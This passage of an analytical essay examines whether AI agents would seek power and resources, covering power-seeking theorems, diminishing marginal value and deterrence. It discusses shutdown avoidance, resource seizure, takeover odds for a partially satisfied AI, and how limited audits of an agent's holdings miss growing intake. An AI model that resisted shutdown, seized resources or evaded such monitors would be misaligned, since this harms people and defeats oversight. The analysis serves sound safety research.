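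Power in this sense has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can go directly to any of n states and stay there. Its power is n/(n + 1), the average value of the highest of n random numbers. That is 0.50 with one state, 0.67 with two, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred, and another 900 states add less than 0.01 in total (own arithmetic).

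But the main theorem measures how often an agent prefers a larger set of possible end states, not how much it gains. Suppose one path leads to ten end states and another to 90. The best of all 100 lies on the larger path 90 per cent of the time, but the best state there gives only 0.08 more reward on average than the best on the smaller path. If the larger path also reduced the reward by 0.05 in every later step, agents would choose it only about 54 per cent of the time, and if it reduced the reward by 0.1, about 31 per cent (own arithmetic).

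The theorem rules out this kind of systematic drawback by treating rewards symmetrically. For every reward function that penalises the larger set, it also includes versions with the rewards swapped between states. Drawbacks that reliably come with having more resources, whether because of people or physics, would break this symmetry.

One-off losses disappear for a different reason. Turner and colleagues prove the theorem for γ = 1, where an agent maximises its long-run average reward, so taking 100 unrewarded steps to reach the larger set of options makes no difference. At γ = 0.99, that delay reduces the value of whatever the agent reaches to about 37 per cent, and an agent that could enter the smaller set at once would nearly always do so (own arithmetic). At γ = 0, only the reward for the next step would count. They also prove a result for every γ, but it requires that the larger set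 contain an exact copy of the smaller one.

One application is shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown. Similarly, most randomly chosen reward functions for the video game Pac-Man make it better to avoid the ghosts, because dying leaves only the "game over" screen.

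Turner and colleagues discuss resources only at the end of their paper, where they conjecture, "extrapolating" from their results, that agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents when γ is close to 1. A proof would have to show that more resources lead to more end states, and that the extra states are worth what the agent gives up to get the resources. They prove that an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave open how often agents with γ near 1 would choose that action, and they give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

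Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, whereas the worry is about agents that want to disempower people. He also questions the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favor entering it and never leaving. Replying that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between counting 100 sheep and 101 means giving up on counting states.

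The same is true of resources. A hundred states with independent rewards give an agent a power of 0.99, but a hundred that always have the same reward give it only 0.50, no more than a single state (own arithmetic). Another tonne of steel may make possible many new states that the agent values almost equally. So the theorem about end states doesn't need an account of falling marginal value, but the conjecture about resources needs one, and the paper doesn't give it.

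### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees, in which the final outcome depends on an agent's series of choices and on chance. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney compares four definitions of "wider range". He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that its utilities are random but not all equal, with no outcome favoured in advance.

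| Definition | When one position gives more power than another | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | It also lets the agent change each of those lotteries slightly in any direction | Almost always |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after exchanging the names of outcomes | At least half the time |
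| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after exchanging the names of outcomes | More than half the time |

The first two results have simple proofs. Under inclusion, the agent can still choose anything it could have chosen before, so it can't do worse, and for some utilities it does better. Under interiority, it can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it does better whatever its goal. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might give this kind of power, though only with "quite a bit of idealization".

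Both results allow for falling marginal value, because they don't depend on the size of the improvement. Interiority even has a limit, since an agent that can already make its favorite outcome certain can't move to a position that is more powerful in this sense. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps testing because it never quite reaches certainty.

The size of the improvement matters as soon as power has a price. Tarsney considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. Let U₁ be its expected utility in the more powerful position, U₀ in the less powerful one and U₋ after the bad outcome. It takes the risk if the probability of the bad outcome is below

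(U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − U₋).

If an agent would have no chance of success after a failed attempt to gain power, the risk of failure it accepts depends on how much the extra power would help. It would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent to raise its chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, but only about 1 per cent to raise it from 98 to 99 per cent (own arithmetic). Falling marginal value doesn't remove the motive to seek power, but it greatly reduces the risk the agent would accept.

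Tarsney also points out that most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents would do. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them or raise the probability of one to 25 per cent, which lowers the others to about 8 per cent each. An agent that likes all but one outcome would rather rule that one out, because its chance of a good outcome is then 100 per cent instead of 92. An agent that likes only one outcome would rather make that one more likely, because its chance is then 25 per cent instead of 11 (own arithmetic).

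He thinks the results are more informative if an AI could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives, he thinks the results may be relatively uninformative. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

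### How far an agent would go

Thorstad argues that showing agents will pursue power is not enough to support fears of catastrophe, because it doesn't specify how much power they will pursue. Money helps with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues shows this.

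One way an agent could come to disempower humanity is what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, in which the agent cares about people but an achievable amount of some other goal matters more to it. Whether this happens depends on marginal value. Suppose an agent gives the disempowerment of humanity a value of −10. If each million tonnes of paperclips is worth 1, it prefers 11 million tonnes to leaving people in charge. If the total value of paperclips levels off at 5, no amount of them could outweigh the disempowerment (own arithmetic). An agent whose value for paperclips levels off could still do great harm if it gave human disempowerment too little weight, which Thorstad treats as a separate danger.

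He doubts that developers would deploy agents with either fault. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumors for research when he told it to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The refusal suggests the model understands the moral objection, but it doesn't show what the model would do with real power.

Gallow addresses the more abstract claim that agents with random desires would seek resources. He proves that in a single decision between two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In his example, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance.

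An agent that makes only one decision can't improve its position for later, which is the main reason to acquire resources. Gallow also considers series of choices, where the bias can be large. If an agent can take today's prize or wait to choose one of four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be its favorite, it waits 80 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). But he notes that a preference for having further choices is not a preference for safety or wealth. If playing Russian roulette were the only way to get more choices later, random desires would often favor playing.

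Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent cares about. Tarsney's main results assume that it cares only about the final outcome. Gallow lets it have desires about everything, including its own actions, so an agent with random desires may simply dislike gathering resources. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent's desires, it is just as likely to enjoy gathering them, so on balance agents may still lean toward seeking power.

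How strongly agents with random preferences lean toward seeking power depends on how much they gain from it. Suppose that, apart from that gain, an agent's preference between seeking power and not seeking it is normally distributed around zero. If the gain equals one standard deviation, the agent seeks power about 84 per cent of the time. If the gain is a tenth of a standard deviation, that drops to 54 per cent (own arithmetic). The bias toward acquiring more resources therefore shrinks as their marginal value falls, until random agents are almost as likely to leave them as to take them.

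### When taking more costs almost nothing

Defenders of the arguments can reply that a small gain is enough if the agent uses up even less to get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if a superintelligent AI has no preferences about what happens to people, anyone who expects it to leave them alone must show that the resources where they live aren't worth the effort and resources needed to take them. Showing that there is much more energy elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent could take both. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules in living matter, and people have readily gained a surplus from such resources.

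The same reasoning applies to trade. In the model, an agent trades with people only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. If it became much more powerful than humanity, it might gain more by taking.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks diminishing returns alone would make an agent stop. But it still needs an argument that the cost is close to zero. Gallow objects that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so claiming that costs will be low for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires. For the AI with the milk, even a second's delay is a cost, however intelligent it is.

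Greater ability can still make acquiring resources easier or less risky, even if the agent's desires stay the same. If an agent can copy itself, one copy can fetch the milk while another gathers energy, and a very powerful agent has less to fear from people who object. This argument is therefore strongest for agents that nobody could stop. An agent that depends on its operators risks losing its income if it takes more than they allow, and a tiny gain would not justify that risk.

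An agent is also easier to deter when it has little to gain. Suppose one agent values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to it, and another values every unit equally. If both already have a billion times the Earth's resources, taking the Earth adds only about a billionth of a point to the first agent's utility, so it would leave the Earth alone if it valued people's survival at a millionth of a point. The second agent gains as much from the Earth as from any equal amount it took before (own arithmetic), so it would leave the Earth alone only if it cared about people more than about everything it could make from the Earth.

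However, an agent built on Earth would have to decide early whether to take the Earth's resources, while it had very little and a further unit was worth most, even to the logarithmic agent. Early resources would also help it obtain later ones, so their return in the saving model is high. It would leave them alone only if it could expand nearly as fast without them, or if it cared enough about people to accept the delay.

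## Which objectives give a stopping point

Falling marginal value stops an agent from acquiring more resources only if acquiring them has a cost. Even when the next unit is worth almost nothing to the agent, it will take the unit if it costs less than it is worth.

### How far a small cost goes

Suppose each further unit costs the agent k, in the same terms in which its objective measures value. The agent stops at the amount w where the value of another unit has fallen to k. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), another unit is worth 0.01 × e^(−0.01w), so the agent stops at

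w = 100 × ln(0.01/k).

| Value of another unit | Stops at, if k is one in a million | Stops at, if k is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × e^(−0.01w) | about 921 | about 2,303 |
| 1/w² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/w | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 (linear value) | never | never |

(own arithmetic)

At the higher cost, the first two agents stop at nearly the same amount. When the cost falls to a millionth of that, the first agent acquires 2.5 times as much as before and the second a thousand times as much. The first agent's holdings stay small because its marginal value falls quickly, not because its total value has an upper limit, since the second agent's total value has one too. The agent with linear value acquires without limit if k is below 1 and acquires nothing if k is above 1.

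The cost per unit can also change as the agent acquires more. If the w-th unit costs w/1,000, even the agent with linear value stops at 1,000 units. But suppose the w-th unit is worth 1/w² and costs only 10/w³, because large operations are cheaper per unit. Every unit after the tenth is then worth more than it costs, so an agent that reaches ten units never stops, even though each unit is worth less than the last (own arithmetic).

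A one-off penalty affects whether an agent starts acquiring, but not where it then stops. An agent with the first utility function and 300 units has a value of 0.95 out of a possible 1, so it would refuse a one-off penalty of more than 0.05, however large the prize. An agent with linear value would accept any one-off penalty for a large enough prize (own arithmetic).

### What could supply the cost

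Effort stops many people from acquiring more. An AI agent may not mind effort, and if it does, the penalty per unit acquired falls as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose an hour of work reduces the value it gets by 0.001 and brings in 1,000 units, so the penalty per unit, k, is one millionth. If it later gathers a million units an hour, k is one billionth. The first agent in the table would then stop at about 1,612 units instead of 921, and the second at about 31,600 instead of 1,000 (own arithmetic).

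Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do everything for it (*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The lazy AI would only have to build this servant once, and acquiring further resources would then take it almost no effort.

They accept that developers could train a model to turn down work and act as if it were easily satisfied. But they predict that the laziness would be superficial and would not survive in an AI capable of, say, curing cancer. They think it is simpler for a planner to push toward a goal than to push only a little and also avoid building anything that pushes harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because these are less profitable. The point about profit is easy to accept, but the prediction about what training would produce is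 untested.

Delay can also be a cost, as it was for the AI fetching milk, unless a copy of the agent can gather the resources.

Detection and retaliation can stop even an agent with linear value. Suppose each unit it takes carries a one in a million chance that someone notices and takes everything away for good. The more it has, the more it stands to lose, so it stops at a million units. By then it has run a 63 per cent risk of losing everything. An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) stops at about 921 units, having run a risk of about 0.09 per cent (own arithmetic). Falling marginal value makes an agent much easier to deter. But if having more resources also protects the agent, the risk per unit may fall as it acquires more, and either agent might continue past these points.

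Developers could also subtract a penalty from the objective for each unit the agent acquires. If the penalty were the same for every unit, an agent that values every unit equally would take either everything or nothing, so the penalty per unit would have to rise with the total. It would also have to cover resources that copies, servants or business partners hold for the agent. Otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by having others acquire resources for it.

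### Holding little and taking in a lot

A limit on an agent's reserve does not limit its intake. An impatient agent with linear value, like the paperclip maker that makes all its clips at once, keeps no reserve. If it could get 1,000 units a day instead of one, it would use all 1,000 each day. Its balance would be zero every evening in either case, so an auditor who checked only the balance would not see the difference in intake.

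Conversely, an agent can hold a large reserve and take in very little, like the one that can use only 10 units a year and lives on the interest from 250 units.

A fixed ratio of reserve to income does not limit the size of the reserve either. If an agent always holds three years' income, and its income starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year, its reserve grows from 3 units to 3,072 in ten years (own arithmetic). The ratio never changes, so someone who monitored only the ratio would miss this growth.

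Stachurski and Toda's limit on an impatient household's wealth depends on the household's income in the same way. If wealth shrinks by 3 per cent a year before income is added, it can't stay above about 33 when yearly income never exceeds 1, or above about 33,000 when yearly income never exceeds 1,000 (own arithmetic).

If income has no upper limit, wealth has none either. Stachurski and Toda prove that the probability of ever larger fortunes still falls at least as fast, up to a constant rate, as it does in a process driven by income alone. This offers little reassurance about an agent that can increase its own income, because the bound on the probability of extreme wealth loosens as its income grows.

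### When an agent can buy income

Households in the saving model can't buy a higher wage, but an AI agent might be able to buy something that raises its yearly income, such as a stake in a business.

Suppose an agent can pay a price p once to receive one extra unit of income every year, starting next year. If β is 0.90 and the agent's income is safe and its consumption level, the extra income is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 units today. In general, it is worth β/(1 − β), and the agent buys if p is lower than that. With β at 0.90 and a 2 per cent chance each year that the extra income stops for good, it is worth only about 7.5 units (own arithmetic).

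At a constant price of 6 and with no risk, the agent never stops buying new sources of income. Each purchase returns 16.7 per cent a year, so βR is 1.05. With CRRA utility and ρ = 2, its income and consumption eventually grow by about 2.5 per cent a year for ever (own arithmetic). The same agent would save nothing in a bank account that paid 4 per cent, so its account might stay empty while it accumulated sources of income without limit.

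The agent stops buying income if the price rises enough. Suppose the first extra unit of yearly income costs 5, and each unit bought raises the price of the next by 0.1. With β = 0.90, the agent will pay at most 9, so it stops after buying about 40 units. With β = 0.98, it will pay up to 49, so it stops at about 440 (own arithmetic). These amounts depend on the agent's patience (β) and on how quickly good investments run out. How fast its marginal utility falls affects only how quickly it reaches them.

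Risky investments can remove the upper limit even if the agent is impatient on average. Ma and Toda give a formula for the share of its wealth that a very rich saver with CRRA utility consumes. If returns are independent from year to year, the share is

1 − (E[βR^(1−ρ)])^(1/ρ),

provided that this is positive. The agent's other income doesn't appear in it. Take β = 0.90, ρ = 2 and an investment that returns 1.4 or 0.75 with equal probability. The average βR is about 0.97, and the agent consumes about 4 per cent of its wealth each year. A good year and a bad year together leave it with 97 per cent of what it had, apart from new income, so with ordinary luck its wealth shrinks. But ten good years in a row multiply its wealth by 19, and twenty would multiply it by about 370 (own arithmetic). No amount is too large for a lucky enough agent to reach. With many agents, a few of them probably would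 become very rich, even though most would not.

### An AI that buys power

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that spends resources to gain the power to take more. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which people don't trade and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People's power ranges from 0 to 1, and a person with power s holds f(s) in resources. The AI's goal is paperclips, and it starts with no power or resources.

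To reach power y, the AI must use up c(y) in resources, an amount that rises more and more steeply with y. It then takes everything from people with less power than y and makes paperclips with what is left after subtracting c(y). At the margin, each extra unit of power brings in f(y) and uses up c′(y).

The AI takes everything if f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every level of power. Gans gives another sufficient condition, which is that people's holdings rise with power no faster than the marginal cost does and the last step to the top still brings in more than it costs.

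For example, suppose everyone holds the same amount, so f(s) = 1. If c(y) = 0.4y², even the last step uses only 0.8 units of resources per unit of power and brings in 1, so the AI takes everything. It uses 40 per cent of all resources to gain power and has 60 per cent left for paperclips. If c(y) = y², it stops at y = 0.5, having taken half of all resources, used a quarter to gain power and kept a quarter (own arithmetic).

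Falling marginal value doesn't change how much power this AI acquires, as long as it always values having more resources. The AI spends resources to gain power, so it chooses the amount of power that leaves it with the most resources. An AI with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) would acquire the same amount as one with linear value. Falling marginal value matters only if the AI must also give up something else it values to gain power, or risks losing what it has.

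The AI also has to carry out each step using only resources it has already taken. Gans therefore has to assume that the first step requires no resources, for instance because the AI can persuade or trade with the weakest people. If the first step requires any, an AI with nothing can't begin, even if taking everything would leave it with a large surplus.

The argument so far assumes that the AI can increase its own power. Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialized in gaining power. If the paperclip AI switched on such an AI, the new one would become stronger, take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI foresees this and doesn't switch the new AI on, because it faces the same problem that people face with the AIs they create.

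The paperclip AI would still use AIs that specialize in research, because they don't gain power directly and would share its reason for not building an AI that does. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get resources only through voluntary trade, so it couldn't make people worse off. But this limits how the AI gets resources, not how much it gets. If it outbid everyone for steel, people who needed steel could be worse off even though every sale was voluntary.

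The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist a safer goal, such as gaining power and then handing over the resources. Gans argues that the specialist could never be certain it had finished its job. Since being switched off is permanent, the specialist might refuse to stop and keep using resources that the paperclip AI wanted. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps testing whether it has met its goal because of the same uncertainty.

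Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. An AI might also gain power by running more copies of itself or buying more computing time, and neither requires an AI with a different goal.

Self-restraint also depends on how certain the AI is of losing control. Suppose it has 300 units, and switching on the specialist would give it a 10 per cent chance of almost unlimited resources and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. If its utility were linear in resources, it would take the gamble. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), it would refuse, because keeping its 300 units has a utility of 0.95 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.10 (own arithmetic). Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's lazy AI has a reason to do without a servant if it can't be sure what the servant will want.

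### When only part of an objective is satisfied

An AI trained on many tasks may end up with many preferences. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would probably want ever more resources, because a set of preferences can't be fully satisfied if even one of them is open-ended. A diver, for example, wants only enough oxygen but may also want to keep making the world better. If an AI has one open-ended preference and all its others are satisfied, it will prefer to put all remaining resources into that one.

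They add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one is hard to satisfy. If each preference had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of having at least one open-ended preference would be 40 per cent for an AI with ten preferences and 92 per cent for an AI with fifty (own arithmetic).

An AI with a single modest goal might keep acquiring resources, like Bostrom's paperclip agent. If it wanted only a particular car to be red, it could use more resources to defend the car against aliens who might arrive millions of years later. This argument requires the AI to be extremely patient, because even with an annual discount factor of β = 0.9999, something a million years away has almost no weight (own arithmetic).

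The claim that one open-ended preference is enough to keep an AI acquiring is true only when costs are small compared with that preference's weight. Suppose the AI's other preferences are satisfied, and its open-ended preference makes each further unit worth 0.001. The AI stops if a unit costs 0.01 but never stops if a unit costs 0.0001. If the open-ended preference itself has falling marginal value, so that another unit is worth 0.001/w when the AI has w units, it stops at 10 units even at the lower cost (own arithmetic).

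Satisfied preferences can provide some of the deterrent, because they give the AI something to lose. Redwood Research says that an AI's remaining ambitions must not come close to outweighing its fear of being caught. Suppose nine tenths of what an AI values is satisfied as long as it cooperates, and the last tenth requires a takeover. If it trusts its developers to keep satisfying it and would lose everything in a failed takeover, it attempts one only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. An AI that cared only about the takeover would attempt it with any chance of success (own arithmetic).

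This reply is weakest for an AI so powerful that it risks almost nothing, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. For such an AI, even a tiny weight could be enough.

Mixed goals also affect how developers should pay AIs. Forethought considers paying them in points, a score the developers control, which would cost almost nothing. But an AI that was risk-averse about points might also want paperclips and be close to risk-neutral about the resources needed to make them. Forethought therefore prefers to train and pay AIs with real resources. It conjectures that an AI trained to be risk-averse about resources would have to value everything it uses them for in a way consistent with that risk aversion.

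This training could still miss a small open-ended part of an AI's utility. Suppose the AI's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w) + 0.000001w. Above about $921, the last term adds more to the value of another dollar than the rest does. But at $1,000 it has added only 0.001 in total, so small gambles would hardly reveal it. Forethought suggests testing AIs on gambles of up to $100,000. Even at that limit, this AI would prefer a sure $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the prize, though it would give up the $394 for a 50 per cent chance of a trillion dollars (own arithmetic).

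Even if an AI's goals are limited, the limit may be far too high to keep people safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI satisfied with a few solar systems would still start on Earth. It might make the planet uninhabitable in the process, even though its final share would have left plenty for everyone else. It might also want to stop people from building a rival AI.

### Objectives compared

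In the table below, a reserve or intake is bounded if the agent would stop at some amount even if more were available. The table includes a note where the agent does not control its income, because the model then does not determine how much the agent would choose to take.

| Objective or situation | Is the reserve bounded? | Is intake bounded? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, impatient | Yes, at zero | No | Each unit costs less than it is worth, and no investment pays enough to make waiting worthwhile |
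| Linear value, patient, no deadline | No | No | Resources keep growing if the agent waits |
| CRRA utility, impatient, income outside its control | Yes, as a multiple of income | No answer | Savings earn a safe return, and the agent can't buy or take more income |
| CRRA utility, impatient, income for sale | Only if good investments run out | Only if good investments run out | The price of extra income eventually rises above what it is worth |
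| CARA utility, uncertain income outside its control | Not always | No answer | Precaution doesn't weaken as the agent gets richer |
| Falling marginal value, constant cost per unit | Yes | Yes | The cost stays above zero, and what the agent holds doesn't grow by itself |
| The whole objective can be satisfied | Yes | Yes | More certainty or protection would cost more than it is worth |
| One small part of the objective is open-ended | Only if costs outweigh that part | Only if costs outweigh that part | The weight of the open-ended part compared with the cost of another unit |
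| Fixed deadline, no terminal value | Yes, and it falls to zero by the end | Not necessarily before the deadline | The agent can't move the deadline, and its useful consumption may have no limit |
| Score is the final balance | No | No | More money always raises the score, so only time and opportunity limit the total |
| Random shutdown, no terminal value | Yes, if the risk makes the agent impatient enough | Not necessarily | The agent can't cheaply lower the risk |
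| Rising penalty on each unit acquired | Yes | Yes | The penalty outgrows the value of a unit and counts what others hold for the agent |
| Gans's self-restrained AI | Not necessarily | Seizure is, but trade isn't | The AI can't gain power by itself or control an AI that does |
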